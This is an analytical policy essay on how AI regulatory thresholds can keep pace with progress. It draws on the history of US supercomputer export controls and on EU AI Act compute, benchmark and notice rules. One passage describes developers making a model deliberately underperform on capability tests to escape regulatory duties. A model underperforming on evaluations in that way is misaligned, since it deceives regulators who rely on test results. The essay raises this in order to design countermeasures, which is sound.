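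At its usual growth rate, the limit would have risen only about 10% during a 60-day wait. A threshold that follows training runs growing fivefold a year would need to rise 30% over the same period, and after a 180-day wait it would be less than half as high as it should be.

The act also burdened officials by requiring them to check every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery. At first the President could not raise that threshold, but Congress tied it to the notification level in 1999. In January 2002 a Commerce official still reported a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

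### What the auditors found

GAO's most damaging finding in 2000 was that buyers could get around the license limit of 28,000 MTOPS by connecting small computers. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. Connecting the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost.

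However, a cluster was not as good as a single large computer with the same rating. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the best large parallel machines. They were also harder to run, because staff had to do by hand some of the work that a manufacturer's software would automate.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that raising the limit to 190,000 would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. The State Department replied that clustering had made such machines impossible to control. Both could be partly right, because the limit could not stop a determined country from building a cluster but could still keep that country from buying a faster and more reliable machine.

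The auditors also found that officials had not done the security analysis the law required. The President's August 2000 report discussed 22 military uses of computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172. Of those, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the latest increase had opened to civilian buyers. The report did not address how any of these uses would affect American security if Russia or China adopted them.

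The 1996 decision had the same gap. Officials had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that the government could no longer control computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. GAO found no empirical evidence for this in the study. The researchers were also supposed to assess how countries of concern could use the machines, but they couldn't because the government had too little information. The Energy Department finished its own study of the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the limit had gone up.

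The increase to 190,000 rested on a forecast that proved wrong. The administration expected ten companies to sell 32-processor servers based on Intel's Itanium chip by early 2002. When GAO checked in May, only Unisys was making one. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans because they saw no software or customers for such a machine.

The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit. Commerce officials did not formally study foreign supply and told GAO they lacked the resources to do so. Defense officials said the limit was based on the market and the government's ability to control exports, not on the machines' military uses. Computers below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

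Keeping the old limit for another year would have done little harm. In 2001 companies applied for only 16 licenses for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one. An AI agency could likewise depend on forecasts from developers, who know most about their own training runs and have a reason to ask for a higher threshold. It would need enough staff to check those forecasts before acting on them.

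The United States raised the license limit seven times from 1994 to 2002 and never lowered it. The main tightening of the controls was the notification rule, which came from Congress. American allies were more cautious. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, still used a limit of 28,000 when the United States moved to 190,000. They agreed to the American figure in December 2002.

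### Two automatic limits that nobody tried

GAO's 2000 report also lists two proposals for a self-updating limit. Sandia National Laboratories described one based on sales. Every six months, the Commerce Secretary would identify the American processors that had recently entered mass production, and the limit would be a multiple of one such processor's speed.

Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and some companies doubted that the government could keep up. A government official raised a more basic objection, that the formula had nothing to do with national security. The formula would have raised the cut-off regularly without supplying the missing analysis of military uses.

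The other proposal used the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers, updated twice a year. Under this frontier-relative threshold, a computer would need a license if it was fast enough to rank among the top 500, or perhaps the top 100. Supporters liked that anyone could check the benchmark, and that one or two new chips would not suddenly change the limit.

Clusters would have been a problem for the ranking too. By 2006 Chinese clusters made from ordinary parts were on the list, so the rule could have blocked sales of machines that China could already match. GAO did not test whether either proposal would work.

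### Changing the measure

MTOPS had become a poor measure of what a computer could do. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. In 1997 a group of officials, companies and academics found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that the measure needed replacing, but the government raised the limit twice more before switching to a new one.

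MTOPS was harder to replace because the 1998 act referred to it. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a new statute. The administration eventually treated the switch as a change in the control level and sent Congress the report the act required. The new measure took effect in April 2006, more than five years after GAO had called the old one outdated.

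Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the replacement, called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). It counts only high-precision calculations, the kind that matter most for scientific work, and gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

V is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors and S is the peak speed of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights roughly reflect how well the two types of processor performed on real tasks.

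The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a license, while one with vector processors could reach only 0.83 trillion. Officials could now control the specialized machines that worried them most without restricting so many ordinary ones.

The switch also raised the limit, from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 WT. A Commerce Department conversion table, *License Exceptions TSR and APP Levels for Computers and Computer Technology*, matches 190,000 MTOPS with 0.1 WT, so the new limit was roughly 1.4 million MTOPS, or 7.5 times the old one. Officials justified the new limit more fully than before. They considered which computers the Defense and Energy Departments used, what tier 3 countries could build and which machines the government could realistically control.

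With APP, officials accepted that they could not control clusters of ordinary parts and concentrated on machines that were harder to copy. Raising the MTOPS limit could not have achieved this, because MTOPS did not separate those machines from clusters well enough. Training compute has a similar weakness, because it does not separate efficient developers from inefficient ones.

### Later increases were still slow

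The limit continued to rise under the new measure, usually after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on a higher one. They agreed on an increase in December 2009, but the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) left it out because the President had not yet sent Congress the required report. Congress received the report in February 2011, and the new limit appeared in the regulations that June, 18 months after the agreement. Most of the delay came before Congress received the report, and the 60-day wait accounted for only a small part of it.

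Further increases followed in 2012, 2014 and 2016. The Federal Register (2016) published the 2016 increase nine months after the international agreement. If the compute needed for a given AI ability halves every eight months, it falls about 2.2-fold in nine months and 4.8-fold in 18 months.

Officials also forgot to update a separate figure of 500 MTOPS, in a rule about processing license applications, each time they raised the main limit. They noticed this only while preparing the 2006 change. Agencies can avoid this mistake by writing a threshold in one place and having every other rule refer to it.

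## Can capability tests do what an adjusted number cannot?

Capability tests can identify a powerful model even if its developer used little compute, and regulators do not need an estimate of algorithmic progress to use them. But someone has to run the tests, usually after most of the training is over. Most proposals therefore keep a compute threshold and add tests. How a law combines the two determines which models it covers.

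### Four combinations and two models

A law can use compute to decide which models to test, as Transformer recommends, and impose heavier duties only if the tests find a worrying ability. It can instead cover models that meet either condition, or only those that meet both. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 took the either-condition approach, covering models above the compute threshold and smaller models with similar benchmark results. A law can also presume that a model above the threshold is highly capable and let the developer prove otherwise, as the EU does.

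DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far less than the 3.8 × 10^25 used for Llama 3.1 405B, but it received a higher capability score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave DeepSeek-V3 a score of 1.83 and Llama 0.52. The table assumes a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a capability cut-off of 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

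| Rule | DeepSeek-V3 (small, capable) | Llama 3.1 405B (large, weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, tests second | No test and no duties | Must take the test, then has no further duties |
| Either is enough | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered |
| Both required | Not covered | Not covered |
| Presumption that tests can rebut | Not covered | Covered until the developer proves its case |

Only the "either" rule covers DeepSeek-V3. The other three use tests to exempt large models that prove weak, so they don't cover capable models below the threshold. But the "either" rule also keeps the Llama model covered whatever its test results, and it covers small capable models only if someone has a reason to test them.

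Requiring both conditions looks much like testing every model above the threshold, since the same models end up with heavy duties. But a law requiring both may not oblige anyone to run the test. A developer could then avoid the duties by not looking for the ability.

### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU presumes that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk, and it can also add models below the threshold. Under *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

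The Commission's guidelines make this hard. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones. Safeguards do not count, so a company cannot exempt a highly capable model by promising to make it safe. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

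Developers may also have to make their case too early. Under the guidelines, they should estimate compute before the main training run, so they may have to argue from forecasts of test results. Their case would often be stronger two years later, when newer models had overtaken theirs. Under Article 52, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The article does not expressly give this right to a developer whose model entered the class through the presumption.

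The European Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. RTR, Austria's telecommunications and media regulator, lists the others as benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and numbers of users. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

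In practice, the compute threshold determines who bears the burden of proof. The developer must show that a model above 10^25 FLOP is weak, and the Commission must show that a model below it is strong. As algorithms improve and more of the capable models fall below the threshold, more of that burden shifts from companies to the Commission.

A small model that matches the most advanced ones already belongs in the systemic-risk class under Article 51 of the AI Act, even if the Commission has not designated it. However, under the guidelines, its developer is not expected to notify the Commission until a delegated act sets official benchmarks, unless the model is a modified version of one already in the class. The Commission therefore has to find most such models itself.

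### Has the Commission used these powers?

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal or designated a model. It also did not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The list would help outsiders notice a successful rebuttal, because a model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP would be missing from it.

A developer may have sought an exemption without any public record of it. The Commission can withhold trade secrets, and its enforcement powers were only four months old. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so they have had less reason to seek an exemption.

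The AI Office must already have some idea of which companies belong in the class. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions. The open letter that Uuk describes calls for the EU to be able to verify developers' test results as well as their compute figures. The Act provides the legal means for this. According to a 2026 European Commission regulation, the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code.

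### Turning several benchmarks into one score

If the Commission set official benchmarks, it would need a way to combine them. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested 33 models on general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA-diamond), difficult mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). A model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, uses this correlation to reduce many scores to a few underlying measures.

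The method first rescales the benchmarks so that they all have the same average and spread. It then finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. In this case, that sum accounted for 69% of the variation among models, and the researchers treat it as a measure of general capability. Two further measures accounted for 18% and 6%, but the proposal does not use them. With each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the capability score is

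S = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives

2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.8

The regulator then chooses a model it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o only as an illustration, and suggested that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. Nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o. If the reference had been o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two models would have qualified, neither of them DeepSeek-V3. The proposal leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator, and this is as much a policy decision as choosing a number of FLOP.

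The ranking was fairly stable. Leaving out any one benchmark reversed the order of only 3 to 4% of model pairs. But a legal cut-off also has to sort models that are nearly equal. Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o and would have closed the gap with a GPQA result 1.6 percentage points higher.

A score for general capability is also a poor guide to particular dangers. In a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) warns that a model behind the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks that test directly for such behavior, but these are less mature than capability benchmarks. Many of the 144 safety evaluations covered in one survey test only a narrow aspect of safety, and many use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

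### Late results and wrong results

Tests of a finished model come too late for duties such as protection against theft, which still need a compute threshold or another measure available in advance. Developers can test partly trained versions or forecast the final results, but forecasts can miss an ability that appears suddenly. According to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*), people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

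Tests can also make a strong model look weak. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came 31st of 33 in the trial, while DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. R1 ranked low because it kept reaching its output length limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this fault and say a real version of their method would have to be much more rigorous.

A developer could produce a similar result on purpose by training a model to do badly on the tests or giving it poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that customers would see the low score and think less of the model. They also propose that if the regulator gets a much better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's result should count.

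Reputation is a reasonable safeguard for tests of mathematics and programming, because customers pay for those skills, but a poor one for tests of dangerous skills. A company would lose no sales over a low score for helping with biological weapons, so the regulator should run those tests itself or appoint someone independent to do it. The presumption in EU law gives some further protection, because an unconvincing test leaves the duties in place.

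### Would dropping compute mean testing everyone?

Transformer argues that without a compute threshold, developers would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities. They would run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and start-ups would suffer most.

This is a strong argument against requiring full safety evaluations for every model, but simple benchmarks are much cheaper. As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if one run costs more than $1,000 in computing fees or takes a skilled person more than three days. They propose six benchmarks, including two that test longer programming tasks. At those limits, testing one model on all six would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days. Testing the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025 would cost just under $2 million in fees and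 take about 26 person-years.

Most models would not need all six tests, because the proposal exempts any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro from the rest. In the trial, 19 of the 33 models scored below that level. One was DeepSeek-R1, a capable model, so regulators would need to check for faulty runs before accepting a low result. The next step exempts models with less than 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH "respectively". The wording should make clear whether one low score is enough, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA and 45.2% on MATH.

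Requiring the cheap benchmarks only for models above a low compute threshold would reduce the cost further. Vanschoren would reserve the most expensive safety tests for models above a capability cut-off or those intended for high-risk uses. With a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP, this system would have covered DeepSeek-V3.

Mistakes in the compute threshold would then matter less. If the threshold were too low, some developers would run a few unnecessary benchmarks but would not have to meet the full set of duties. If it were too high, though, the developer of a capable model below it would not have to run even those benchmarks.

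### Benchmarks wear out too

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best score on the revised Tier 4, its hardest part, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the leading models. A regulator that had chosen Tier 4 as a demanding test would have needed a new one within 14 months.

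Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum possible score. By that rule, FrontierMath's Tier 4 could stay in use, because even the best model was 2.4 points below that maximum. The regulator could lower the maximum to allow for faulty questions, but it would have to work out how many there were.

The study's own tests were already becoming too easy. The researchers thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025, five months before the study appeared. In the trial, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on it and 95% on MATH-level-5. Perfect results on all four benchmarks would give a capability score of 4.9, so the scale cannot measure improvement beyond that. The researchers recommend updating the tests, the reference model and the testing instructions every six months, with help from an expert group. With updates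 that frequent, a developer could plan a model under one set of tests and finish it under another.

An easy benchmark can still show that a model has passed a fixed level. If the aim is to cover every model at least as good as GPT-4o, it does not matter that newer models all get nearly full marks. But the EU's definition refers to the most advanced models, so its cut-off has to rise as models improve, and the regulator needs harder tests. A common scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index would make it easier to replace tests while keeping the cut-off consistent.

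Tests for a particular danger should stay useful longer than a compute threshold. If evaluators can establish that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, better algorithms do not change what that finding means. The test might still need new questions, but the regulator would not have to estimate how much compute the next developer needs to build such a model.

### Counting users or looking at the company

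A widely used model can do harm without being especially capable. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) gives the example of biases that matter more when many people use the same model. It defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, and proposes that developers report it once they pass a certain size. The Act already presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but this is only one criterion for designation.

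User numbers are a poor guide to the dangers that compute thresholds usually address. A cyberattack may need only one user, and a model that a company uses internally has no public users. User numbers are also available only after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model that runs on private computers. A user threshold therefore makes more sense for duties about bias or manipulation than as a replacement for a compute threshold.

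Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company instead of the model, for example on how much it spends on AI research. A large developer would then stay covered even if it learned to train a leading model with less compute, and the rules could apply to models it had not released. California's SB 53 follows this approach only partly, because its revenue threshold matters only for companies with a model above 10^26 training operations.

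Companies know their revenue and research spending well in advance, and auditors already check many of these figures. At 3% annual inflation, a $500 million limit would lose only about 8% of its real value in three years, although rising AI budgets could push more companies above a limit on research spending much sooner. Research spending is the better measure, because a supermarket chain can have high revenue and train no models. Neither measure would cover a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous ability.

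## How can a threshold move without catching developers unprepared?

Legal certainty means that a developer can find out, before spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run, whether finishing it will bring new legal duties. The developer can then still shrink the model, hire security staff or drop the project. A threshold can change and still give developers this certainty. One that changes every January on a published schedule can be easier to plan around than a fixed one that a legislature is about to rewrite. Lowering the threshold is the difficult case, since raising it removes duties and seldom causes trouble.

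### When it pays to settle the number in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing a law. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, leaves an official or a court to decide afterward. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to settle the answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what an official will decide, and the official has to work it out each time. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what a law requires.

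A rule therefore pays off if it applies often enough:

n × s > R

Here R is the extra cost of settling the rule's content in advance, s is the saving each time someone applies the law, and n is how many times that happens before the rule becomes outdated. If an agency spends $2 million on choosing a compute threshold, and a clear number saves $100,000 in legal advice for each covered model, the agency's work pays for itself after 20 models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 more models will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2026, so a yearly update would be worthwhile. A half-yearly update would not be, if each revision cost as much as the original choice. This calculation undercounts the benefit, since developers just below the threshold also save on advice, but it shows why frequent revision reduces the advantage of having a number.

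Kaplow also distinguishes how complicated a law is from when its content is settled. An index of algorithmic progress is much more complicated than a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is still a rule if the agency publishes each value before developers commit to their training runs. If the agency publishes the value during training, developers face much of the uncertainty of a standard, even though the law contains an exact formula.

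### What courts require

EU law protects legal certainty, which includes protecting "legitimate expectations", or plans that people reasonably based on the existing rules. A leading case, *Berlington Hungary and Others* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015), concerned slot machines. In 2011 Hungary raised the monthly tax on each machine in an amusement arcade fivefold, to 500,000 forints. The arcades said an average machine took in 200,000. The next year a second law banned the machines outside casinos and canceled the arcades' licenses the day after it took effect. Some arcades had already paid to prepare their machines for a central server that the first law would have required from January 2013.

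The Court held that rules must be clear and predictable in their effects, especially when they can harm a business. But a business cannot expect the law never to change and can object only to how a change is introduced. A legislature that cancels licenses must give the holders either enough time to adapt or reasonable compensation. The Court also recognized that a sudden change can badly hurt businesses that spent heavily to comply with the old rules. It left the Hungarian court to decide whether the two laws met these requirements.

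The same principles apply to the Commission when it changes the AI Act's threshold, but a developer would have a weaker claim than the arcades. A lower threshold adds duties but doesn't take away the right to sell a model. The Act's preamble also calls 10^25 FLOP an initial figure, so a careful developer should expect it to change. A developer's best argument would be that the Commission had given it no time to prepare.

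American law offers two narrower protections. One is fair notice, which the Constitution requires before the government punishes anyone. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al* (2012) involved two live award shows with isolated swear words and a drama with about seven seconds of nudity. Under the Commission's 2001 guidance, an important factor was whether a program dwelt on or repeated offensive material. In 2004, after all three broadcasts, the Commission announced that a single swear word could be enough for a violation, then applied the new policy to the earlier programs. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, about $1.2 million in total.

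The broadcasters won because they could not have known about the new policy when the programs aired. Fox won even though the Commission had not fined it, because the finding against it could have increased a later penalty and damaged its reputation. The Commission could still change its policy for future broadcasts.

The other protection limits retroactive regulations. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), health officials had recalculated what Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, owed hospitals for earlier years and demanded money back. The US Supreme Court ruled that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has clearly authorized them. Schwartz's *When Can the Government Issue a Retroactive Medicare Reimbursement Rule* notes that the statute on agency procedure defines a rule as a statement of "future effect". Justice Antonin Scalia added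 in a separate opinion that a new rule may still change the future consequences of past decisions, although a court could find such a rule unreasonable.

An agency that lowered a threshold in May therefore could not fine a developer for failing to file a report in March. It could probably require a report from May onward, even if the developer had planned its run around the old number. Courts mainly protect developers from punishment for what they have already done, so the wording of the threshold law mostly determines whether a developer learns about an expensive duty before or after paying for a run.

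### A run caught halfway

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. On March 1 a developer begins a four-month run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $63 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The developer plans to release the model on September 1. On May 1 the threshold drops to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows whether the model is covered, and whether it would be if the threshold dropped on August 1 instead.

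| Date that decides which threshold applies | Drop on May 1, halfway through training | Drop on August 1, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Exempt | Exempt |
| End of training | Covered | Exempt |
| Release | Covered | Covered |

If the rule goes by the date training starts, the developer can finish as planned. But a competitor that starts an identical run on May 2 is covered, even though the two models may be equally capable.

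If the date training ends determines which threshold applies, the developer learns halfway through that finishing the run will bring new duties. At a steady speed, it has used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP by May 1, so it could stop about a week later and stay under the new threshold. But developers choose a model's size and training schedule to suit the full run, and a model whose training is cut short is usually worse than one designed for the smaller amount of compute. The developer could instead finish the run and use the remaining two months to prepare.

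Using the release date gives the developer four months to prepare, but the developer has to keep watching for further changes until September. If the threshold dropped in August, it would still cover the model, even though the developer had spent the money long before. If the agency announced that drop in advance, the developer could avoid it by releasing the model in July, perhaps before finishing its safety tests.

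Applying the threshold in force when a training run starts protects developers' planning best. This works well for duties meant to help regulators study new models, since regulators lose little by missing a few runs. It is riskier for duties to protect models against theft, because an exempt model is as attractive to a thief as a competitor's covered model.

Ordinary procedures make this kind of surprise unusual. The EU would normally publish a draft of a delegated act about four months before it took effect, so the developer would have known about the May drop since the new year. American rulemaking usually takes longer. Surprises are more likely with export rules that take effect on publication, emergency rules, and formulas whose next value depends on data not yet published.

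### How much notice is enough?

In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues estimate what developers know at each stage of a model's development. Companies plan their computing infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, when they have only a rough idea of the model's size. They design the model 1 to 3 months before training and run smaller experiments 2 to 6 weeks before. By the last 2 weeks, when they commit the chips, they can estimate the total compute with high confidence, though the study's summary puts this decision at 3 to 4 weeks before training. The run itself takes 2 to 6 months.

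If the date that counts is the end of training, a notice period of six and a half months would cover even the longest of these runs from final commitment to finish. Protecting a company from the moment it starts planning infrastructure could take 18 months' notice. The difference matters because training methods keep improving during the notice period. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a new threshold that was right when the agency announced it would be 1.8 times too high after the shorter period and 4.8 times too high after the longer one. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it would be 3.5 times too high after the shorter period and more than 30 times after the longer one. A company that has only ordered chips can still change the model it trains on them, so the shorter period seems long enough.

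If a training run's start date determines which threshold applies, a month's notice may be enough. Runs already under way keep the old threshold, and new runs of the same size soon come under the new one. If the end date determines it instead, a six-month notice period gives developers much the same protection but also exempts many runs that begin after the announcement from the new threshold.

The right period also depends on the duty. A developer can file a report within days, so a reporting duty could start almost immediately. Better protection against theft may require new equipment and staff, which are harder to add in the middle of a training run, so that duty may need a longer period.

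### Making the next number easier to predict

The non-binding projections that Erben and colleagues recommend could be ranges based on training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. If the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP, the projected range would be 2 to 2.2 × 10^26 after six months and 4 to 5 × 10^26 after a year.

Such a range would be much less useful for a threshold that falls as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves between twofold and tenfold a year, the threshold could be anywhere from 3.2 × 10^25 to 7.1 × 10^25 after six months. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 would not know whether the run would be covered. The range would help more if the agency promised not to set the threshold below its lower end except in an emergency.

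The study's allowance for a doubling between half-yearly reviews keeps the threshold from falling behind, but it can set the threshold too high if growth slows. The largest known run only roughly doubled in size between February 2025 and September 2026. Three half-yearly doublings over that period would have raised the threshold eightfold, and regulators might then have had to lower it, which would have surprised developers relying on the higher figure. It would be safer to raise the threshold after larger runs have appeared.

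A limit on each step gives developers a firmer guarantee than a forecast. Suppose the threshold can fall by at most half at each six-monthly review. A training run shorter than six months can overlap with only one review, so a developer that stays below half of today's threshold knows before it starts that the model will be exempt when it finishes. The law would also need to set a minimum period between changes, as the study suggests, or an agency could make two cuts close together. The limit allows a fourfold fall each year. That is enough to keep pace with an eight-month halving time, but if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the threshold would be 2.5 times too high after one year and more than six times too high after two.

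Exempting existing models removes the problem for developers that have already finished training, though a temporary exemption may be enough. The EU gave developers of existing models two years to comply, and it waited a year before enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, a delay that Stan calls a grace period. A threshold change could also delay enforcement, with duties starting at once and fines six months later. Companies could then correct honest mistakes without penalty, but a company that ignored its duties for those six months would also avoid fines.

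An emergency exception weakens all these guarantees, because developers can no longer treat one halving as the worst case. The law can limit this effect by reserving the exception for newly discovered dangers and making the emergency threshold temporary. In an emergency, the new threshold should also apply to training runs already under way, since they may produce the same dangerous ability, but at first it could impose only the duties that address the danger.

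### Rushed runs and runs just below the line

Notice gives developers time to avoid a rule as well as to prepare for it. Erben and colleagues warn that companies may time their development around predictable reviews. Suppose developers get six months' notice of a new threshold, and the rule applies whichever threshold is in force when training ends. A developer whose training run takes four months has two months to start it and still finish under the old threshold. If that is too soon, it could use twice as many chips and train in roughly half the time. If the rule instead applies the threshold in force when training starts, the developer could begin a small run on a few chips the day before the change and expand it later. Rushing may also leave less time for safety work.

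One remedy is to exempt only training runs that began before the agency published its proposal. Developers that started later would have to plan for both the current and proposed thresholds until the agency decided, which could take many months in the United States, but they would gain nothing by rushing to start before the decision.

The agency would need proof of when a run began and how large it was meant to be. The study lists information that developers could provide before training, including the number and type of chips, the expected efficiency, the shortest and longest planned duration and the completion date. A developer that wanted the exemption could file these details in advance. Because each review could at most halve the threshold, only developers planning runs between half the threshold and the full threshold would have a reason to file. The exemption could end if a run exceeded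 its declared compute or lasted more than six months. Some developers may come to update a single model continuously, leaving no clear start date. For them, the law could use the date they commit to a plan that will cross the threshold within a set period.

Developers can also size a run just below the new threshold, as companies do when they price mergers just below a reporting threshold. In the example, a developer that knew about the drop early enough could cut its run from 9 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. With an eight-month halving time, about seven months of algorithmic progress would make up for the lost compute. A company might accept that delay to avoid expensive security rules, but probably not to avoid a short report.

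If the threshold accurately marks a dangerous level of ability, a developer that shrinks its training run to stay below it is doing what the legislature wanted. Usually, though, the threshold is only a rough guide, and models just below it will be nearly as capable as those just above. Shorter notice would leave less time to redesign a run, but it would also catch out the honest developers the notice was meant to protect. An inexpensive capability test for models above half the threshold would address the problem more directly, because a developer that stopped just below the threshold would still have to show what its model could do.
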